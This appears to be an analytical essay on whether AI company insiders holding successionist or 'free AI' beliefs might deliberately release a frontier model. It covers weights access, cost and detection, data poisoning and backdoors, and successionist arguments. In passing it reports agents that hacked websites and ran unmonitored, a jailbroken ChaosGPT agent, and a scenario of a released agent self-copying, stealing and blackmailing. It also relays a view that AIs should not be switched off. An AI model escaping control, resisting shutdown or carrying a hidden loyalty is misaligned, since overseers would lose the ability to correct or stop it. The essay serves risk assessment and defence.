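# AI Company Insiders with Radical Convictions and the Risk That One Deliberately Releases an AI System

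## Why access, skill and motive seldom meet in one person

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their employees can do things with those systems that outsiders can't. A few people who work on AI have said publicly that it should take over from humanity, and others think AI systems should be freed. Researchers who study the dangers of AI have asked whether someone with such a conviction and a company's access might deliberately release a system.

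Few of the people who would want to deliberately release an AI system could do it, and few of those who could would want to. For the world at large, this is a good reason to doubt that anyone will, but the argument may be weaker for people inside an AI company.

### Insiders, weights and agents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly in *Defining Insider Threats*, as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, vendors, repair staff, and the people who develop the organisation's products and know their secrets. At an AI company it would include the researchers who train the systems, and probably a technician at the firm that hosts them or a former engineer. "Insider" here means a person, although *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix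 and colleagues, 2026) and a security executive in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) now use the word for AI systems too.

An insider threat is the possibility that an insider uses their access to do harm. CISA includes carelessness and honest mistakes, which don't apply to a deliberate release. It describes intentional insiders mostly as seeking personal gain or revenge. Someone acting from conviction fits that description poorly, because they may expect no benefit, hold no grudge against their employer, and not even see the act as harmful. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the usual definitions still cover insiders who believe their actions are righteous.

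The most valuable thing an AI company has to protect is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that together determine what it can do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare them to the connections between nerve cells. Weights are data that people can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with building the model. The models that developers keep to themselves cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

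A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so a frontier model this year may not be one next year. Unreleased models count too, and they matter a good deal for insider risk because the developer's own staff are among the few people who can use them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of the AI company Anthropic, which in 2026 kept its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability.

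An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a company cannot reverse this decision, whereas it can always open a closed model later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

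The risk from insiders is limited because anyone content to release a model from behind the frontier can download one today without working at an AI company. Inside access adds the most recent few months of progress. Those months might matter little if last year's models can already do whatever a runaway system would need to do, or if no model can yet. They would matter a lot if the newest model were the first that could keep itself running against people trying to stop it, because those people would have had no practice.

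An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little human direction. Deliberate release means setting an agent running on purpose with no owner or operator in control of it. This differs from an AI escaping on its own, a distinction that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also draws in discussing agents "that no one owns". It also differs from an accident, in which the owner does not intend to lose control. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) covers both cases: an owner may simply lose track of an AI, or may deliberately make it untraceable, for instance by letting it cover its own costs from an anonymous cryptocurrency account.

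Leaking a model's weights is related to releasing it, but a leak gives the model to other people, who may do anything or nothing with it, while a release starts it running as an agent immediately. One person could do both, and a stranger could release a model that someone else leaked.

### Multiplying small shares

To release a frontier model deliberately, a person needs access to it, the skill to run it somewhere its owners cannot simply switch it off, and a motive. If these three were independent, the share of people with all of them would be the product of three small shares, which is very small.

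Invented figures can illustrate how rarely access, skill and motive would meet in one person if they were independent. If one in a million of the world's 5 billion adults has access to a frontier model's weights, one in a thousand has the skill, and one in 100,000 has a motive strong enough to act on, then 5,000 people have access and 5 of them also have the skill. The expected number who have the motive as well is 0.00005, or about a 1 in 20,000 chance that any such person exists.

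But access and skill are related, since most people with access to the weights have it because a company hired them to build and run models. The calculation should therefore multiply the share of people who have access by the share of those people who have the skill, and then by the share of people with both who have the motive. If half of the 5,000 people with access are skilled enough, 2,500 people have both.

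| Invented case | People with access | Of those, skilled | Share of the skilled with a motive | Expected number with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three unrelated | 5,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00005 |
| The job brings the skill | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025 |
| The motive is also commoner inside | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 |

Linking skill to access raises the expected number of people with all three 500-fold, but the chance that even one such person exists is still only about 2.5 per cent. If the motive is a hundred times as common among these 2,500 people as among adults in general, that chance rises to about 92 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. In the real world too, once a job has brought access and skill together, the chance depends almost entirely on how common the motive is among the people who hold such jobs, which nobody has measured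 well.

The motive may not be equally common inside and outside AI companies. People who think AI is the most important thing happening in the world are more likely to work on it, and presumably some of them also hold some of the stranger views about AI's future. But employees have salaries, colleagues and careers to lose, and companies choose whom they hire. It isn't obvious which of these effects is stronger.

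Work on biological weapons supports this picture. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson modelled a biological attack as a chain of independent steps. The model has a few very powerful actors and a great many weak ones, and more power means a better chance of completing each step. When the chain is long, a successful attack probably comes from a powerful actor, because weak actors almost always fail at some step. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most.

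For an outsider who wants a frontier model, the hardest step is presumably getting past the company's defences to the weights. An insider whose job involves the weights has already completed most or all of that step, and so may succeed with far less power than an outsider would need. Specialists in AI security seem to reason similarly. The research organisation RAND sorts would-be thieves of model weights into five grades by capacity, and Zhang notes that it puts insiders in the third, together with criminal hacking syndicates. A single skilled outsider with a few weeks and up to $10,000 is one grade lower.

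However, the model is weaker for insiders because it treats its steps as independent, and an employee's steps may not be. Someone who takes a large file and then fails to keep an agent running has already attracted attention. Skill at training AI models also differs from skill at hiding, paying for computers under a false name or evading the police, so the table's figure of one half may well be too high. A capable enough agent might do some of that work itself, which is a reason to raise the figure.

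### Who raised the possibility

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, contains one of the fuller early discussions of deliberate AI release. It treats unleashing AI agents as a form of malicious use, alongside bioterrorism, and gives ChaosGPT as an example. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to destroy humanity and attain immortality. The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead, hack computers or keep itself running, and it achieved neither goal.

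Whoever made ChaosGPT had the motive, or at least found the idea funny, and had enough skill to assemble an agent, but lacked a model capable of doing what they asked. The case is therefore little evidence of what would happen with a much better model, and Hendrycks and his colleagues used it only as a glimpse of what more advanced systems might make possible.

Their list of possible motives includes wanting to cause harm for its own sake, losing work to automation, and becoming attached to a chatbot and wanting rights for it. It also includes "accelerationism", the wish to speed up AI development and remove restrictions on it, which they call alarmingly common among leading researchers and technology leaders. Most people on the list could not get near a frontier model. Accelerationists in those positions could, so they are the only group in the passage that comes close to having both motive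 and access. The evidence that their view is common is thin, consisting of remarks by a few prominent figures, some of whom welcome AI as humanity's successor. Such remarks show that some senior people hold the view, but not how many of their colleagues share it, and they are no evidence that the speakers would break a law.

Another argument in the 2023 paper applies fairly well to a workforce. If many research groups could each publish something dangerous, the group least worried about the risk decides for everyone, because only one needs to publish. Employees with access to the same weights are in the same position, so it helps little that 2,499 of them would never consider a release if one would.

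Two years later Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues more bluntly that people could lose control of AI gradually, as society comes to depend on it, by accident, if AI research automates itself too fast, or because one individual unleashes a single "capable, unsafeguarded AI agent". It imagines the agent copying itself across scattered data centres, stealing cryptocurrency as North Korea has done, and blackmailing people, and then hacking robots and spreading biological weapons. This scenario is speculative, with no experiment behind it, and each stage is open to dispute. It also barely considers other people's defences, which may use AI too.

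The words *capable* and *unsafeguarded* matter more for the insider question than the scenario does. An agent is capable if it runs on something close to a frontier model, and unsafeguarded if whoever runs it can remove the developer's restrictions. A person holding the weights of the newest models gets both, which the general public seldom does.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss insiders directly in a separate chapter on information security. They write that some people in AI organisations might release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology, and that others believe AIs themselves should be free. They recommend that companies defend against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but regard a defence against the strongest states as implausible. They do not connect the two chapters, but the combined worry is that the individual who unleashes the agent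 is an employee who thinks it right to do so.

By 2026, writing on AI security regularly included employees who act from conviction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists ideology, money and foreign recruitment as reasons a single insider might steal years of research in minutes. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers secret tampering with models, lists ideologically motivated employees alongside foreign recruits and people with a grievance. It rates insider threats as "moderately likely", but that rating covers all of these motives together, so it doesn't show how likely the ideological one is. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds contractors, and the risk that people with privileged access misuse a model inside the company without removing it.

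### How rare is the motive?

Biology offers a rough check, because many people in it also have dangerous access and skill. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) repeat an estimate that some 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens. Yet most of the Swiss life scientists who discussed misuse for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* rated the risk very low. They reasoned that many of the tools had been around for years and had led to only one large-scale case, the anthrax letters of 2001.

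It appears that thousands of people can have both access and skill for years, and almost none of them do anything terrible. This is probably the best single reason for calm about AI companies, but the comparison is loose. Sending anthrax did not require making a new pathogen, so the 30,000 are not quite the right population, and few microbiologists believe that pathogens should replace humans. The one exception also makes the record less reassuring. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax at a US Army laboratory. If so, the attack came from inside the small group of people who already had both access and skill.

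Whether AI companies are in the same position or a worse one depends on what their insiders can access, what they believe, and how often people act on such beliefs.

The expected number of people who meet all three conditions depends on how many have access. All 2,500 people in the invented example could access the weights. If the company limited access to 100 of them, the expected number would fall from 2.5 to 0.1, even if nobody's opinions changed. Access also includes what an employee could start on the company's own computers without taking a copy of the weights.

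The figure for motive combines the share of insiders who think a release would be good with the share of those who would act on that belief. One insider in a thousand might be ready to act because one in ten holds the belief and one in a hundred of those would act, or because one in 500 holds it and half of those would. These would be very different companies, and they would need different precautions. Surveys can, with some difficulty, measure what people believe, but they are much worse at identifying who would deceive their colleagues and risk prison for it. Most people with extreme opinions never commit a crime because of them, so evidence about who would act has to come from what trusted people have actually done.

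## What people inside an AI company can reach

AI companies grant several kinds of access separately, and each would be useful in a different way to someone who wanted to release a system. One employee may talk to an unreleased model all day without touching its weights, the file that contains the model, while another maintains the machines that store the weights and hardly uses the model. Access to the weights matters most. An insider may also be able to use unreleased models, help train them, use some of the company's computing power, and draw on knowledge that nobody has written down.

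### The weights

Few people who use a model need access to its weights. Customers and most staff send it text and get text back, while the weights stay on a server. Researchers who train a model or study its inner workings need more access, and some of their usual software reads the weights directly. A smaller group can approve a complete new copy of the weights, for example when the company sets up another data centre.

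For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggested that a company that wants to stop insiders let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a restricted channel, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

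Those are recommendations, and no AI company appears to have published its own count, then or since. In April 2026 *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommended that companies report roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. It recommended giving these figures to regulators in confidence, because details of a company's insider defences could help a malicious insider. That is a fair reason, but it means the public may never learn how many people have access, and the risk depends heavily on that number.

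It is plausible that anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred people at each frontier company can copy the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, judges that security at these companies is broadly equivalent to the RAND level at which the limits of 100, 50 and 20 apply. If the companies also kept to those limits, about 20 people in each could copy the weights. But a company can be broadly at that level without meeting every requirement. *Risk Reporting* quotes Anthropic's February 2026 statement that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more security than the company had yet achieved, and *AI Security Priorities* still lists tamper-proof hardware for storing weights as something to develop.

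The number of people with access matters less if that access is narrow. RAND describes a secured machine on which researchers can run any experiment they like, but which limits outgoing data so tightly that less than 1 per cent of the weights could leave in a year. Someone with that access can do most of their job but cannot take a copy of the model. Frontier models already ran to terabytes in 2024, which also makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice.

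### Unreleased models and models without filters

Staff can use unreleased models without having access to the weights. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting*, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic was withholding a model apparently more powerful than Mythos, and SiliconANGLE added that Anthropic's employees were using it heavily.

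Internal models may also lack the safeguards in the versions customers use. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which have no built-in safeguards, so that safety teams can measure what a model could do if misused. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes "model organisms", which researchers train to deceive, cheat or hide their abilities in order to study how such behavior develops, and models given extra training in a dangerous subject to see how capable they become. Safety work needs all of these, but a leak of a model trained to misbehave would presumably be worse than a leak of the one on sale.

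An insider could misuse such a model without taking it out of the company, and the model might also supply skills the insider lacks. *Risk Reporting* therefore asks companies to measure how much more an internal model helps with dangerous work than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. Laws in California and New York now require frontier developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but mostly let the companies decide what to include.

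Far more people have this kind of access than can access the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people could use Anthropic's models through feedback platforms without the biological filters between May 2025 and April 2026. A few contractors also got into Mythos Preview without permission, but nobody took any weights. Some outside testers work with pre-release models that have reduced hacking safeguards, so Anthropic has asked them to commit to a set of precautions, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

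The figure of 50,000 is the largest published for access of any kind, but it doesn't measure how many people could deliberately release a model. Those contractors could put questions to a model running on Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic could log the questions or cut off access. They may have been able to get dangerous answers, but they had no copy of the model to run elsewhere.

### Tampering with training

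Someone who tampers with a model's training changes what the model does without taking it out of the company, which goes on running and selling it, unaware of the change. *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse (for instance, slower or less intelligent), from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

The mildest form of subversion is a general political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The worst case is a secret loyalty, in which the model needs no trigger and serves somebody's interests in every setting, adapting its behaviour to avoid detection. *AI Integrity* judged that models were not yet capable enough to scheme on a person's behalf like this but might be in the near future. The first part of that judgement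 becomes less reliable with each new generation of models.

Whether an attacker needs to be an insider depends on which stage of training they target. In pre-training, a model learns from large amounts of text, much of it public, so an outsider can publish malicious text and hope that the developer collects it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by putting text in public code repositories, which let users get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Frontier models are much larger, so the result may not hold exactly for them, but it suggests that size alone does not protect a model.

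An outsider who plants text cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters, enters the training data or has the intended effect. It is also unclear whether such a blunt method could produce a secret loyalty.

Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, uses smaller and mostly private data, so an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with it, although some of the data comes from ordinary users' feedback. An insider can also see how the filters work. *AI Integrity* suggests that companies may check this data less carefully because they are focused on attackers from the internet. It cites an experiment in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked.

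| Form of tampering | Does it need inside access? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning pre-training data | No | The attacker can't tell whether the data will get in or work |
| Poisoning post-training data | Usually | Testers may catch a backdoor, especially if the trigger appears openly in the data |
| Altering finished weights | Yes, or a break-in | The damage shows up against earlier saved versions |
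| Swapping in another model | Yes, or a break-in | Digital signatures on each saved version would expose the change |

Junior technical staff and senior executives are the people best placed to deliberately release an AI system. Junior researchers and engineers handle the data and the training runs, and their daily work attracts less attention than an executive's decisions. Senior executives may be able to override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence whoever reviews it. For this reason, *AI Integrity* argues that executives deserve particular scrutiny. That seems right whether the motive is conviction or ambition, since the people who make the most radical public statements about AI's future are often founders and senior scientists.

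Tampering differs from deliberate release because the company still operates the model. *AI Integrity* considers attackers who want a model to serve them or a foreign state, whereas someone who wanted AI to be free would want it to serve nobody. That case has had little attention, although it would take the same access. The insider would benefit from the company continuing to pay for the computers, but could not count on the change surviving further training. The company could also withdraw the model as soon as it discovered the tampering.

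### Computing power

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of specialised hardware. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, RAND's lead author cites estimates that training GPT-4 took $78 million and thousands of processor-years. Researchers at AI companies use some of this hardware for experiments, and many routinely start AI agents. An employee might therefore start an agent on the company's machines without stealing anything.

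How soon anyone would notice is uncertain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the risk report that Anthropic published in August, which records an instance in which unmonitored agents ran without restrictions and had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz also describes an Anthropic test in which models wrongly had open internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. The company found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. That was an accident, and an employee acting deliberately might be more careful, so a deliberate release could be harder to notice.

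Anthropic says it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". Controls against accidents may do little to stop someone trying to get around them. The company's ownership of the machines is probably a better safeguard, because it can switch them off, and colleagues who want the same capacity have a reason to ask who is using it. An agent on company computers has not escaped the company's control until it also runs somewhere else.

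### Know-how

A later RAND report covers the methods and insights behind a model. A company cannot lock these up on one server, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. They can leak in a conversation or from a screen that someone else can see, and anyone who resigns takes some of this knowledge with them.

Know-how is probably the least useful thing an insider has for a deliberate release. An insider who knows how to train a frontier model would still need the money to do it. Know-how would help more in running a stolen model, because whoever holds the weights also needs the architecture, the design the weights fit into, but RAND noted in 2024 that many more people know the architecture than need the weights. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that employees do not even learn about new capabilities much faster than outsiders, and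 notes that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it.

### An outsider with the best open-weight model

People outside the AI companies can legally have an open-weight model they download, and nobody is looking for them. An insider has access to a better model, but would probably lose their job, and perhaps go to prison, for getting it out.

The insider's lead over an outsider depends on two gaps. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and internal models are further ahead than released ones. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by about a month of progress, though Mowshowitz suspects the lead was larger. In a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. If the Singapore figure covers only released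 models, the insider's lead in late 2026 is between about four months and a little over a year.

A month's lead now means a larger capability gap than it used to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. A model one year behind would be at a little over a third of the frontier's level on such a measure at the old pace, but at an eighth at the new one. The capability gap can therefore grow even as the lag in months shrinks.

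How much insiders matter depends on the size of the gap. On the invented figures for access, skill and motive, 50 of the world's adults have both the skill and the motive. With no gap, all 50 could release a model as good as any insider's, and the 2.5 insiders in the most worrying case would add little to the risk. If only the newest models could survive a release, the 50 outsiders would pose no risk and all of it would come from insiders. A small gap is therefore a reason to worry less about insiders in particular, but not about deliberate release overall.

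The advantage is also temporary. A model that only insiders can reach today will probably have an open-weight equivalent within a year or so, and others will have had that time to prepare for it. This assumes that somebody keeps publishing strong models and that companies do not hold their best ones back for longer. *Risk Reporting* predicts they might, because releasing a model that is good at AI research helps a company's competitors. Model 2 may be an early example, although Anthropic could have had other reasons for holding it back.

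*Model access for third-parties* calls the difference between what employees and outsiders can use the "model access gap", and proposes giving safety researchers outside the companies the same access as staff. This would bring more scrutiny to internal models, but it would also give more people insider access. The added risk depends on the form of access, since a researcher who can only query a model is a much smaller risk than one who holds its weights.

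### What a thief would still lack

An insider with a complete copy of the weights would still need somewhere to run them, because a frontier model is too large for a laptop. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on what people need to use a model once its developer has made it available, lists computing infrastructure among the basic requirements.

RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At that rate, an agent producing 100 tokens a second without a break would cost about $43 a day, or $16,000 a year. But a large provider gets such prices by sharing its machines among many users, whereas a thief would have to pay for enough hardware to hold the entire model, even if it was rarely used. Running many agents, or one that had to keep moving, would cost much more. An employee of one of these companies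 might be able to cover this from their salary for a while, but an agent meant to keep running after its releaser was gone would need its own income.

Keeping the theft secret is harder. If only 20 people can copy the weights, an investigation starts with 20 suspects, so access limits also make a thief easier to identify. Governments would probably get involved too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A government willing to restrict authorised users this way would presumably work hard to find a stolen copy.

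An agent that tried to solve these problems itself, by hacking into new machines or paying for them, would leave traces that people could follow.

An insider could also look for a partner. *Risk Reporting* warns that insiders may work with foreign governments or criminal organisations, and a government could provide computers, money and a place to hide. This would suit a spy or someone who wanted to be paid, but it would be a poor fit for someone acting on the belief that AI should be free, because a state that paid for the computers would expect to control the model running on them.

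## The belief that AI should succeed humanity, and how common it is among AI developers

An insider who could get a frontier model out of a company would still need a reason to do it. One possible reason is successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Several well-known people in AI, including a Turing Award winner, have publicly defended versions of it. But successionists hold the view for different reasons, and some of those reasons count against releasing any model that exists today.

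### Machines as humanity's children

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children. He expected them to inherit our culture but not our genes, learn from us, outgrow us and go their own way, while the biological line faded out like ageing parents. He also thought people might join the machines by transferring their minds into them. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as early proponents of the dream that technology will free the mind from the body.

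Torres (2026), in *AI Successionism Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism because they want to become the superior beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres expects this to end the human species too, since enhanced people would have little reason to keep everyone else around. People who hope to live on as software still have reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, because it might kill them first.

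Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that AI should succeed humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page calling digital life the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution". Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a news report that Page accused Musk of being a "speciesist" for preferring humans, and that Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. These are other people's accounts, and Page does not seem to have set out the argument in writing.

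The charge of speciesism comes from the debate about animals. If a pig's pain is as bad as a similar pain in a person, discounting it because it is a pig's is a prejudice, and the same would be true of a conscious machine's pain. But this only gives the machine an equal claim to moral consideration. To conclude that machines should take over, one also has to believe that they would be better or more numerous than humans, and that there isn't room for both.

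Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), has been much more open. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes a 2015 talk in which he asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life, and a later statement that "we should not resist succession". In 2025 the writer David Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes. Sutton compared AIs to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that nothing about human DNA was sacred, that most species die out, and that it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back. He was describing what he could accept under that condition,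 rather than anything he proposed to do.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turned a similar idea into a movement in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The movement advocates building advanced AI as fast as possible. Prominent investors have praised e/acc thinkers or put the label in their online profiles, but some may simply want less regulation, and technology investors have a financial interest in building faster.

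Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks what kind of AI would deserve to take over, and calls such an AI a "worthy successor". At an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, attended by a Vox reporter, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now. He thought we should let machines carry the flame if they could take it much further and have better experiences than any of ours. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) describes a related idea of Faggella's called "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. In Shapiro's account, potentia gives humans a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe this but no longer does.

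### More wellbeing or greater fitness

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay that opposes every form of successionism, distinguishes people who would accept AIs replacing humanity because AIs might have more wellbeing from people who would accept it because AIs might be evolutionarily fitter, meaning better at surviving and spreading. The two arguments often appear together.

The argument from wellbeing starts from total utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting every sentient being equally. Suppose a unit of resources produces *h* units of wellbeing when a human uses it and *a* units when an AI does. If there are *R* units of resources and humans get *x* of them, the total wellbeing is *hx* + *a*(*R* − *x*). If *a* is larger than *h*, every unit that passes from humans to AIs raises the total, so the total is highest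 when humans get nothing. This is true however small the difference between *a* and *h* is, as long as AIs can keep turning extra resources into wellbeing at the same rate.

Critics of utilitarianism invented such a being, the "utility monster", as an objection to the theory. According to AI Frontiers, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary" and took it more seriously, but stopped short of giving it everything. They discuss a compromise in which AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. On the formula above, this lowers total wellbeing by less than 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian with the slightest doubt about whether AIs feel anything therefore has a reason to keep humans alive, because doing so sacrifices so little wellbeing.

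AI Frontiers replies that nobody can control the future so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs. This may be true of a few people, but nobody has faced that choice, and many people who find a theory convincing on paper balk at its worst conclusions.

People who make the argument from fitness see evolution as a movement towards greater intelligence, complexity and use of energy, and think humans should help it along, or at least not get in its way. Verdon speaks of following the "will of the universe". The argument doesn't depend on wellbeing, since an AI that felt nothing could still be fitter than humans. A universe full of unconscious machines would therefore count as a success on this view, but as a total loss to someone who thinks wellbeing is what matters.

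Even if the argument from fitness is right that more intelligent beings are bound to win, it also doesn't follow that their victory would be good. Its inevitability would be a reason to prepare for them, as Sutton recommends, but an odd reason to break the law to help them, since they would win without anyone's help.

People don't always fit either description. AI Frontiers counts Sutton among the accelerationists, but his talk of the "best universe" suggests he has a standard other than survival. Faggella's flame of consciousness is closer to the argument from wellbeing, while his potentia is closer to the argument from fitness.

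### Replies to successionism

One objection concerns how a replacement might happen. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to Earth to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than us, and they have hopes of their own. Alexander expects that even Page would want humanity to defend itself, and thinks this is no more prejudiced than a Native American not wanting to be wiped out by English colonists. He argues that the rights to life, liberty and property come first, and that aliens who ignore them are not as superior as they think. On this view, the future need not always be human, but an AI that takes over by force is the wrong successor.

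This reply will not persuade strict utilitarians, who believe that a large enough gain in wellbeing can outweigh any right. It is more persuasive to people who think AIs would be our moral superiors, since it is hard to see how a morally superior being could begin by killing billions of people who wanted to live.

Vox's reporter raises a different problem with the cosmic perspective. Successionists say that AIs would be more valuable than humans, and the reporter asks to whom. Value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good objection to ranking species by intelligence or complexity, because an intelligent universe in which nobody felt or wanted anything would apparently be valuable to no one. It is a weaker objection to the argument from wellbeing. If AIs were conscious, their happiness would be valuable to them, and successionists could say that there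 would be far more of it than human happiness. Humans could still prefer their own survival without making a mistake, but they could not claim that the AIs' happiness counted for nothing.

Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, finds successionists inconsistent because they treat humans as expendable yet give them a vital part in the history of the universe as the species that makes the machines. If nothing about humanity is special, it is unclear why the machines it makes should be special.

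A simpler weakness in Sutton's comparison with children is that parents hope their children will outlive them but don't agree to be killed by them, and societies restrain grown children who become violent. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has met a number of people who think of AIs as humanity's children. He objects that developing AI doesn't require sacrificing humanity.

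AI Frontiers proposes dropping impartiality altogether in favor of a theory called Eigenism, which holds that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Parents may then put their own children first, and humans may put humanity first while still treating AIs decently. Most people live roughly this way. But people have also used closeness to excuse not caring about foreigners, so the theory has to explain why they should draw the line at their species rather than their tribe.

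### Estimates without a survey

The best-known estimate comes from Critch, who wrote in 2024 that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, seemed to be okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

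Such conversations are good evidence that the view exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Critch writes about extinction, so people may have sought him out to argue about it. Someone who says over dinner that humans had a good run may be joking, provoking him or describing a mood. He gave a range without saying exactly how many people he had asked or what he had asked them. If "hundreds" meant 300, 1 per cent would be 3 people and 10 per cent would be 30. Even if those 300 were a random sample, finding 3 successionists would be compatible with a true share of about 0.2 to 3 per cent.

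AI Frontiers credits Critch with two more precise estimates. About 5 per cent of AI professionals think that AI will be fitter than humans and that we should embrace our extinction, and about 10 per cent are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. These are also one person's estimates, and they are hard to reconcile with his 2024 figure. If the two groups don't overlap, they add up to 15 per cent. His earlier maximum was 10 per cent, even though it included people who would sacrifice humanity for other reasons, such as personal gain or anger at what humans have done to the planet. He may have changed his mind, or the two groups may be largely the same people.

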